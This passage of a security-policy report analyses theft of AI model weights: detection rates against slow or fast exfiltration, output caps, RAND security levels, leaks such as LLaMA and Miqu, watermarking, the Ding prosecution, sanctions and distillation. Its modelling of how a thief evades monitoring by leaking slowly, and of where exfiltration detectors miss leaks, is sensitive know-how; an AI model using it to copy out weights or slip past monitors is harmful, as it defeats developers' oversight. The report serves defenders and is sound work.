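The following extension is this report's own. Let M be the amount of data and r the speed at which the thief sends it. Suppose that the company detects him at a rate of k × r^a per day, where k measures how good the monitoring is and a measures how steeply detection rises with speed. The transfer takes M/r days, so the expected number of detections is k × r^a × M/r. If detections come at random, the chance that none happens before he finishes is

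exp(−kM × r^(a−1)).

Speed affects the thief's chance of success only through r^(a−1), so copying more slowly helps only if a is greater than 1. If a is exactly 1, speed makes no difference. If a is less than 1, copying more slowly lowers the thief's chance, because the extra days add more risk than the lower speed removes.

The table shows the thief's chance of success for the 3.6-terabyte model, with k set so that the company has a 5% chance of detecting him each day at 10 megabits a second.

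| Speed | Days needed | a = 0 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | 333 | almost 0% | 18% | 58% | 84% |
| 5 megabits a second | 67 | 3% | 18% | 30% | 43% |
| 10 megabits a second | 33 | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 20 megabits a second | 17 | 43% | 18% | 9% | 3% |

The value of *a* depends on how the company looks for thieves. If its staff search servers for intruders' software, their chance of finding it doesn't depend on how much data is leaving, so *a* is 0, as Brown and colleagues assume. If they inspect a random sample of outgoing data, every gigabyte carries the same risk and *a* is 1.

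If defenders look for unusual volumes of traffic, a is probably closer to 2. Traffic varies from day to day, and averaging over more days reduces this variation only in proportion to the square root of the number of days. A leak at half the rate therefore takes about four times as long to detect.

An experiment in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) gives a rough estimate of *a* for one detector. The detector repeats a server's work on a trusted machine and adds up the evidence from small discrepancies over many responses. On one model, raising the leak rate by a factor of about 1.8 cut the median number of responses before an alarm from 85 to 30. If the thief's exposure is measured in responses, this implies an *a* of about 1.7, so the thief would do better to leak slowly.

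That estimate is based on only two leak rates and one model. The formula also fits this detector only loosely, because the detector raises an alarm once enough evidence has built up, not at random. It missed some slower leaks within the test's 250 responses, and on another model it missed every leak by the better informed of two simulated attackers. But it raised no false alarms. A detector that often raises false alarms is of little use against a patient thief, because staff learn to ignore it.

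A company can make slow copying much less useful to a thief by combining detection methods. Suppose it monitors traffic with a equal to 2, as in the last column of the table, and its staff also have a 1% chance each day of finding the intruder on the server. A thief who copies at 1 megabit a second now has a 3% chance of success instead of 84%, because he has to go undetected for 333 days. If he copies faster to reduce the number of searches, the traffic monitoring is more likely to detect him. His chance of success at the best speed is about 22%, which is too low for a thief who needs 50%.

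### A cap on outgoing data

Everything so far depends on the company noticing the thief, but a cap on how fast data can leave the servers limits the thief even if nobody notices. Copying M bits through a channel that carries at most R bits a second takes at least M/R seconds.

| Cap | Shortest time for a full copy | Share copied in 8 hours | Chance of finishing unnoticed at the cap, with 2% daily detection |
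|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 8 hours | 100% | 99% |
| 100 megabits a second | 3.3 days | 10% | 93% |
| 10 megabits a second | 33 days | 1% | 51% |
| 1 megabit a second | 333 days | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The cap stops the loud thief, even one who doesn't fear arrest, because the staff can respond before he finishes taking the weights. With a limit of 10 megabits a second, a company that takes eight hours to respond loses 1% of the weights.

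The quiet thief has to stay at least as long as the cap requires. If a is greater than 1, he may already be copying below the cap, in which case the last column understates his chances. But he still can't finish copying the model any sooner, and by then the company may have released a better one. If the wait halves the value of the prize for a thief whose loss originally equalled that value, his threshold rises from 50% to 67%.

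Security planners have adopted the idea. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends building limits into hardware around the isolated area that holds the weights, because such limits work even if nobody detects the theft. A thief who has taken over a server could switch off a limit set in its software. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) aim for a similar result in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* by checking a server's responses. A thief then has to leak slowly to avoid getting caught, and their proofs give an upper bound on how fast he can do so.

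A cap's main weakness may be that it has to let customers' answers through. Brown and colleagues assume a service with about 100 million daily users, each of whom receives ten pages of text, or 240,000 bits, a day. That adds up to 24 trillion bits a day, nearly as much as the whole model. A thief who used all of that capacity would cut off the customers, and they would notice. But if he could use 1% of it, he would need 120 days to steal the model.

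If each user also receives one picture a day, the service sends out 51 times as much data, and an attacker using 1% of the capacity could copy the model in less than two and a half days. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest physically separating the servers that run the language model from the place where finished pictures and speech go out to users, so that the language model's servers need to send out little more than text. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also assumes that the model is much larger than the output that must leave, and calls for other controls where it isn't.

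This may be one reason the experts RAND interviewed disagreed so sharply about rate limits. Some called them extremely useful and said they would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and greatly harm legitimate use. A company that uses its weights only for internal research can set a low limit, but one that serves video to millions of people from the machines that hold its weights can't.

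A network cap does not stop a thief from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, which can hold a few terabytes. Brown and colleagues leave this kind of theft out of their model. RAND includes it and recommends that companies facing intelligence services ban devices near the equipment that stores the weights.

Even so, the size of the weights gives defenders an unusual advantage. Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that companies could protect the weights even from sophisticated states, because almost nobody, including most researchers, needs direct access to them. He thinks good design could make stealing a model much more expensive than recreating it. A thief who can build an equivalent model shouldn't value the stolen one at more than the money and time it saves him, which puts an upper limit on V for that thief.

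### RAND's two scales

A rate cap is one of many protections, and RAND's framework is meant to help companies decide how many they need. It matches each category of operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, with a security level, from SL1 to SL5, that should be able to stop operations in that category.

| Operation | Approximate resources | Who might run it | Examples of what the matching security level adds |
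|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1: a second login step, access logs |
| OC2 | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone | SL2: weights kept only on servers, rapid response to incidents |
| OC3 | Ten people, several months, $1 million, or an insider | Crime gangs, disgruntled employees | SL3: software that lets staff use the weights with less risk of copying, decoys |
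| OC4 | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Leading state-backed groups | SL4: hardware limits on output, staged thefts |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities | SL5: a completely isolated network |

Each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND describes SL1 to SL4 as likely to stop the matching operations, but says only that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations at its level. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, partly because some of the equipment didn't exist yet.

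The experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought that SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### Whether a stronger attacker might refuse

RAND defines its categories cumulatively, so an OC4 operation can do whatever an OC3 operation can. But RAND's feasibility scores, which run from 1 to 5, also depend on the attacker's willingness, and a more capable attacker isn't necessarily more willing.

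Suppose a crime gang and a state's hacking unit are both considering a loud theft. The gang has a 20% chance of finishing before the company cuts the connection, and the state's unit, with better tools, has a 45% chance. The gang would lose a tenth of the prize's value if caught, so it needs only about a 9% chance of success to make the theft worth trying, and it goes ahead. The state would lose as much as the prize is worth, so it needs a 50% chance and declines. An accurate feasibility score for this method could then be lower for the stronger attacker than for the weaker one, and a single ranking makes this easy to overlook.

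RAND's definitions resolve part of this objection. Each score describes the actor in the category most capable of carrying out the attack, not a typical one. OC4 covers many state-backed groups, so one that is both skilled and indifferent to accusations, as North Korea's cryptocurrency thieves seem to be, can keep the score high. RAND also asked the experts whether the attacker would go ahead "when necessary to steal model weights". A state that prefers quiet methods but would use a loud one as a last resort should therefore still get a high score for the loud method.

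The categories also describe operations rather than the organisations behind them. A state that won't risk its best team on a noisy theft can hire a gang instead, and the theft then counts as an OC3 operation.

Another reply is that a company using the scores doesn't have to know which kind of attacker is bolder if it meets SL3. OC3 mixes crime gangs with insiders, who have much less expertise but much better access. The defences against the two groups only partly overlap, so RAND put both sets into SL3. SL4 includes everything in SL3, so it also protects against a method that gangs would use but states would refuse.

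For an OC5 operation, the state may no longer mind exposure much. If the prize becomes ten times as valuable to the state in the example and the loss stays the same, the state's threshold falls from 50% to 9%, and it should attempt the loud theft. But the loss may grow too, because the victim's government would probably retaliate harder for the theft of a more important model. If the loss also grows tenfold, the threshold stays at 50%, so even a state's top-priority operation may have to be quiet.

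These replies mostly deal with cases where a weaker attacker is bolder than a stronger one. They are less convincing when the weakest attacker able to carry out an attack is unwilling to. RAND generally places a defence in the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 for the method the defence blocks, although it also adjusted the levels after consulting experts.

Suppose an OC4 group could break into a data centre with armed men but never would, while an OC5 operation might. The method gets a 1 for OC4, and the defence against it first appears in SL5. A company at SL4 is then relying on the OC4 group's reluctance without knowing it. If the company trains a model valuable enough to change the group's mind, it has no protection against an armed break-in.

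Willingness also affects how often an attacker tries. RAND's scores describe a single operation, and RAND warns that repeated attempts are more likely to succeed. If a gang has a 5% chance each time and doesn't mind failing, 20 attempts give it a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A state that has a 40% chance but will risk only one attempt is less likely to get the weights. The 64% figure assumes the attempts are independent, which overstates the gang's chances, because a company that has caught one thief will probably fix whatever let him in.

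A single ranking is therefore good enough for choosing a minimum level of protection, but a poor guide to who will attack and how. A company could improve on it by scoring each method twice, once for whether the attacker could use it and once for whether they would. It could update the first score when the attacker's skills or its own defences change, and the second when it trains a more valuable model or its government's relations with a rival get worse.

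### Secrets too small to slow down

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapt the 2024 scoring method in RAND's later study of algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They don't describe a separate score for willingness. Experts judged whether each attack was feasible, yes or no, and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to the five-point scale. A score of 3 may therefore mean that the experts disagreed, not that they all thought the attack moderately likely to succeed. They could even have agreed about the attacker's skill but disagreed about whether he would dare to try.

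The bigger change is that the company also has to protect important insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that these often have no "size defense", since an employee can give one away in a casual conversation. The weights in Brown and colleagues' example contain about 120 million times as much data as ten pages of text. A cap that makes the weights take 33 days to copy out would let those pages through in a fraction of a second, so a thief taking them doesn't have to choose between speed and stealth.

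Companies therefore have to limit who knows each insight and watch the people who do. The experts in the study worried most about human sources, including employees who reveal things by accident. Some proposed measures, such as giving different people slightly different false details to trace a leak, mainly deter employees who are afraid of being identified. Fear of exposure may thus matter more for protecting a company's ideas than for protecting its weights, because a cap can slow the theft of weights whether or not the thief is afraid.

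## After the theft: secret use, sale, publication and tracing

Once a thief has copied a model's weights out of the company's network, data caps and alarms can no longer stop him. If no alarm went off, the company's chance of learning about the theft depends mostly on what the thief does with the copy.

*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post by Banerjee, describes a thief's main options. The thief can run the model in secret, perhaps after training away its safeguards so that it will help with mass surveillance or weapons development. He can also sell the weights, offer the model to customers over the internet, or publish the weights for anyone to download. The chances of recognition in this table are rough judgements, since nobody has measured them.

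| Use | What the owner can examine | Chance that the owner recognises the copy | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret use | Nothing, unless a spy or defector talks | Very low | States and large companies with their own AI chips |
| Private sale | Nothing, until a buyer is careless | Low, but higher with each buyer | Insiders, criminal gangs, brokers |
| Service for customers | The model's answers | Fairly high | Companies beyond the reach of the owner's courts |
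| Publication | The weights themselves | Very high | Activists, pranksters, perhaps a state using a front persona |

Banerjee thinks secret use is most valuable when the owner hasn't released the model yet. If a developer has an internal model that makes AI research five times as fast, a country that steals it could speed up its own research and might overtake the developer. The developer might grow suspicious if a rival suddenly caught up, but the rival's own research could also explain that.

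A sale brings in money but lets more people know about the theft. Banerjee suggests that other countries might pay more than $100 million, though he doubts that the weights are worth that much if freely available models are only a couple of months behind the best. Suppose each buyer has a 5% chance of giving the copy away within a year. The seller then has a 95% chance of staying hidden for that year with one buyer and a 77% chance with five.

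People already trade in other stolen software. Peter Williams, a former executive of the US defence company L3Harris, pleaded guilty in 2025 to stealing trade secrets, according to Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026). In February 2026 the United States sanctioned Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian broker of such software, along with his company Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, as the law firm King & Spalding describes in *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The conviction and sanctions would not stop any customer who had already received the software from keeping it.

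Serving a stolen model to the public is probably the worst choice for the thief. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia would make no money because it has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices, and that the model's owner could sign up as a customer and test it.

Banerjee's list leaves out ransom. A gang could demand payment for keeping the weights private, as ransomware gangs already do with other stolen files. The demand would alert the company to the theft, but paying would be a poor bargain because the company couldn't check that the gang had deleted every copy.

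### Would a state publish?

Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish stolen weights, because its diplomatic relations would suffer if the world knew it had robbed an American company. Hackers who believe that all AI models should be free might still publish them.

Diplomatic consequences deter a state from publishing stolen weights only if someone can trace the theft and the state cares about those consequences. A state could publish the weights through a front persona, as Russia probably did with the Democratic Party's documents, and a country already under heavy sanctions has little more to lose. But publication would also give the weights to all the state's rivals, which is another reason to keep them to itself.

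That reason is weaker for a state that can't make much use of the model. A government with few AI chips might gain more by publishing a stolen model, and so wiping out an American company's lead, than by running it slowly in secret. It could also use the model for a year and then publish it once a better one appears. Banerjee's prediction is therefore most convincing for states that are trying to win the AI race.

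Banerjee also thinks hacktivists are very unlikely to be able to break into a leading AI company, unless AI makes attacking much easier than defending. But the people who published weights in the best-documented leaks may not have needed to break in.

### Leaks that became public

NovelAI, a service that generates stories and anime-style pictures, was breached in October 2022, and its source code leaked. In May 2023 an anonymous Hugging Face user, stopleakedmodel (2023), posted a notice in Japanese saying that the trained model had also leaked, after unauthorised access to the company's GitHub account and a second code store. The user warned that people who used pirated copies could be liable. An anonymous notice is weak evidence, but it suggests that someone thought the copies were still in use seven months after the breach.

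The LLaMA leak is better documented. Meta offered this language model to approved researchers on 24 February 2023, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. A week later the whole package was available through a link on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Users quickly put copies on other sites, and Meta filed takedown requests. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes the leak as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. In June, Senator Hawley's office (2023) warned the company in a letter that models like LLaMA, once public, would always be available to criminals.

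The French company Mistral lost a model through a customer. Around 28 January 2024, someone using the name "Miqu Dev" posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. Users suspected that it was Mistral's, partly because it expected prompts in the same format as Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, the company's chief executive, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an old model. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, he apparently didn't demand its removal, and only suggested that the poster consider giving credit. Though old, the model beat every language model except GPT-4 in one benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

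Meta and Mistral had both given weights to outsiders, so whoever published the weights could have had legitimate access. This fits Banerjee's view that publishers are unlikely to be states, but it doesn't show that publishers are ideologically motivated hackers, and the person Mensch described sounds more like a fan.

Two incidents in 2026 exposed code, with no sign that weights leaked too. A hacker revealed source code and customer data from the music generator Suno, according to an automated news summary, OECD's *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach* (2026). Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, released 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code through a packaging error, according to another automated summary, OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026).

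As with other covert operations, the public knows only about the cases that somebody revealed. We therefore can't infer from these leaks how often states steal weights and run them in secret, or whether they have ever done it.

### A record hidden in the weights

Brown and colleagues tested a forensic watermark that hides a 128-bit record in a single layer of a language model and is meant to survive further training. The record gives the exact time and the origin of the copy, such as a particular data centre or server.

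The method first adds spare bits to the record so the record can survive some errors. It then spreads the bits over R randomly chosen weights by moving each weight slightly up or down. Each shift is 6σ/√R, where σ is the typical spread of the layer's weights.

Such small shifts are enough because the owner knows which weights moved and in which direction, and can add the shifts up with the right signs. When a single bit is spread over 10,000 weights, each weight moves by only 6% of σ, which nobody would notice, but the shifts add up to 10,000 × 0.06σ, or 600σ. The natural differences between the weights mostly cancel out and add up to only about √10,000 × σ, or 100σ, so the signal is six times as strong as the noise.

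Brown and colleagues also chose the shifts so that ordinary further training would disturb them as little as possible. After they trained the model on another 1.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), fewer than 3% of the hidden bits were wrong, and they used the spare bits to recover the whole record without error. Computing the watermark took a tenth of a second on one Nvidia chip, so a company could easily give each server's copy a different record.

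Brown and colleagues did not test whether a thief could remove the watermark on purpose. In the same paper, they show that a thief can shrink a small model to a sixteenth of its size before sending it out, then restore most of its performance by training it on 1 billion tokens, over 800 times as many as in the watermark test. Compression and retraining on that scale might damage the watermark even if the thief wasn't trying to remove it. A thief who obtained copies from two servers could also compare them to see which weights differed.

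The owner needs the weights to read this watermark, so it works on a published model or one that police have seized. For a model that a thief offers to customers, Banerjee suggests training the model beforehand to give an unusual response to a secret phrase, which the owner can later type in as any customer could. Further training might weaken the response, and other thieves can block the phrase once the owner has revealed it in court.

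### Proving the theft and proving the culprit

An accused company could claim that the owner made up the watermark after the fact. With billions of weights to choose from, anyone can find some that happen to spell out a message. The owner can guard against this claim by giving a neutral party the list of marked weights before any theft.

Even then, the owner has proved only that the model is its own and which copy it came from. If Meta had put a different mark in each approved researcher's copy of LLaMA, it could have worked out whose copy ended up on 4chan. But that researcher might have uploaded it, passed it to a friend or been hacked. Similarly, a company caught running stolen weights may have bought them from the thief.

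The chance that a thief is identified is the chance that the owner recognises the copy, multiplied by the chance that investigators then work out who took it. If these are 95% and 20% for a published model, the thief faces a 19% chance of identification. For a model run in secret, the chance of recognition might be 2%, which, with the same 20% chance of attribution, leaves a 0.4% chance of identification. The penalty would then have to be more than 250 times the thief's gain to outweigh it. A better watermark would not help, because the owner never sees the weights or the model's answers. The owner's government would instead need an informant, an intercepted message or access to the thief's network.

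### Prosecuting the insider

The best-known prosecution for stealing AI secrets involved documents rather than model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages about its AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he uploaded files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023, while pursuing business opportunities in China.

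Ding tried to hide what he was doing. According to prosecutors, an intern used his identification card so that he would seem to be at the office while he was in China. But he also told investors there about his experience with Google's technology, and a former US defence official quoted by The Wire China was struck by how blatantly he advertised it. Even so, officers did not search his home until 6 January 2024, more than 19 months after the first upload. Judge Vince Chhabria later called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, so a more careful insider might have avoided being caught for longer.

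In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. His lawyer had argued that he "never used them, never transferred them", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). On 20 August Judge Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors had Ding's files and his application to a Chinese government talent programme, but these did not convince the judge of his intent.

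Each theft charge carried up to ten years in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. On 1 September Ding received a sentence of one day less than 12 months, above the standard range of zero to six months, and he must pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

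A sentence like this might deter an engineer who hopes to start a company with his employer's secrets, but it would do less to stop a rich buyer from recruiting him. Suppose an insider thinks he has a 50% chance of going to prison for a year, and regards that year and the end of his career as a loss of $5 million. A bribe of $2.5 million would make up for the risk, and that is 2.5% of the $100 million that Banerjee thinks a country might pay for the weights. A court could be much harsher on someone who stole weights, since US sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms for larger losses and a leading model costs a great deal to train.

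### Sanctions on the people around him

On 19 October 2026 the US State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, along with the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. The department said it acted because MiraclePlus had provided seed money in return for a stake in Zhisuan, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan and says nobody contacted it beforehand, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

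The United States had used this law on trade-secret theft only once before, against Zelenyuk and his companies, and never against Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry objected, and a week later it published draft rules for punishing foreigners accused of stealing Chinese trade secrets. The draft would let China stop them from trading with the country or making new investments there, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). American companies could therefore lose business in China because the United States acted to protect Google's secrets.

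MiraclePlus has a lot to lose. It has backed some of China's most promising start-ups, two of which are considering listing their shares in Hong Kong. Other investors may now look more closely at where a founder's technology comes from. But an intelligence service that steals weights for its own government doesn't need outside investors and isn't harmed by sanctions on a start-up programme.

### Threats between states

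Governments can also threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the attempt, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating if necessary to physical attacks on data centres. Each state should then hold back because it expects its project to fail.

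The threat works against a project that rivals can see and still have time to stop. A theft of weights may be over before the victim notices, and a bomb can't destroy copies that nobody can locate. The victim's government could attack the data centres where the thief runs the model, but only if it knew which ones they were and was willing to risk a war over a theft it might not be able to prove.

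Mutual deterrence might still make weights less attractive to a state that wants to dominate, since using a stolen model to race ahead would make that state the next target for sabotage. A state that only wants to keep up has less to fear, and might even prefer theft to sabotage because theft narrows the gap without damaging anything. States also have to watch each other's AI projects to know when to intervene, which gives them a reason to break into the companies that hold the weights.

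Prosecution, sanctions and retaliation all come after the thief has the weights. He can't credibly give them back, and the victim can't reward him for deleting them because it can't verify that he did. The copy loses value as better models appear. If its value halves every six months, the thief has had 89% of the total benefit after 19 months, the time between Ding's first upload and the search of his home, so stopping him then would deny him only the remaining 11%.

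The penalty alone therefore has to outweigh nearly the whole gain, and it has to fall on whoever made the decision. In the Ding case, an engineer and a handful of companies have so far borne the consequences. A government that obtained a leading model through people like them could consider the theft well worth it. Trade sanctions on its whole economy, or a credible threat to its data centres, might deter such a government, but the victim would need much better evidence than prosecutors had against Ding.

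### Copying a model by questioning it

A company can also imitate a rival's model without obtaining its weights. It sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. In 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese firms of doing this to Claude through networks of accounts, in violation of Anthropic's terms. The OECD summary is headlined as "model theft", but the firms would have received only Claude's answers and not its weights.

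Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't easily check its account records. According to the Associated Press, China's commerce ministry says the country's achievements in AI have nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, but the ministry was responding to the sanctions over Ding, not to Anthropic.

Distillation is much easier to notice than a successful theft of weights, because the owner receives every question and can look for accounts that behave alike. But being noticed does the copier little harm. He loses some accounts, but he can open new ones and say that he was an ordinary customer. His main problem is quality. Brown and colleagues note that models made this way usually perform much worse than the original. Researchers have extracted the exact final layer of a model through queries, but that layer is a small part of the model.

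Even an inferior imitation of a model reduces the temptation to steal its weights. Suppose the stolen weights would be worth 10 to a company that would lose 4 if caught. By the earlier rule, L/(V + L), the company needs a 29% chance of success to justify the theft. If it can get an imitation worth 6 by asking the model questions, the theft adds only 4, and the chance it needs rises to 50%.

This effect is weakest for the models a thief would want most. Nobody outside the company can query an unreleased model, and a government that wants help with weapons may not want to reveal its questions to an American company. For a model already on sale, successfully blocking the suspicious accounts would lower the threshold back to 29%, so a developer that cracks down on distillation should expect more interest in stealing its weights.
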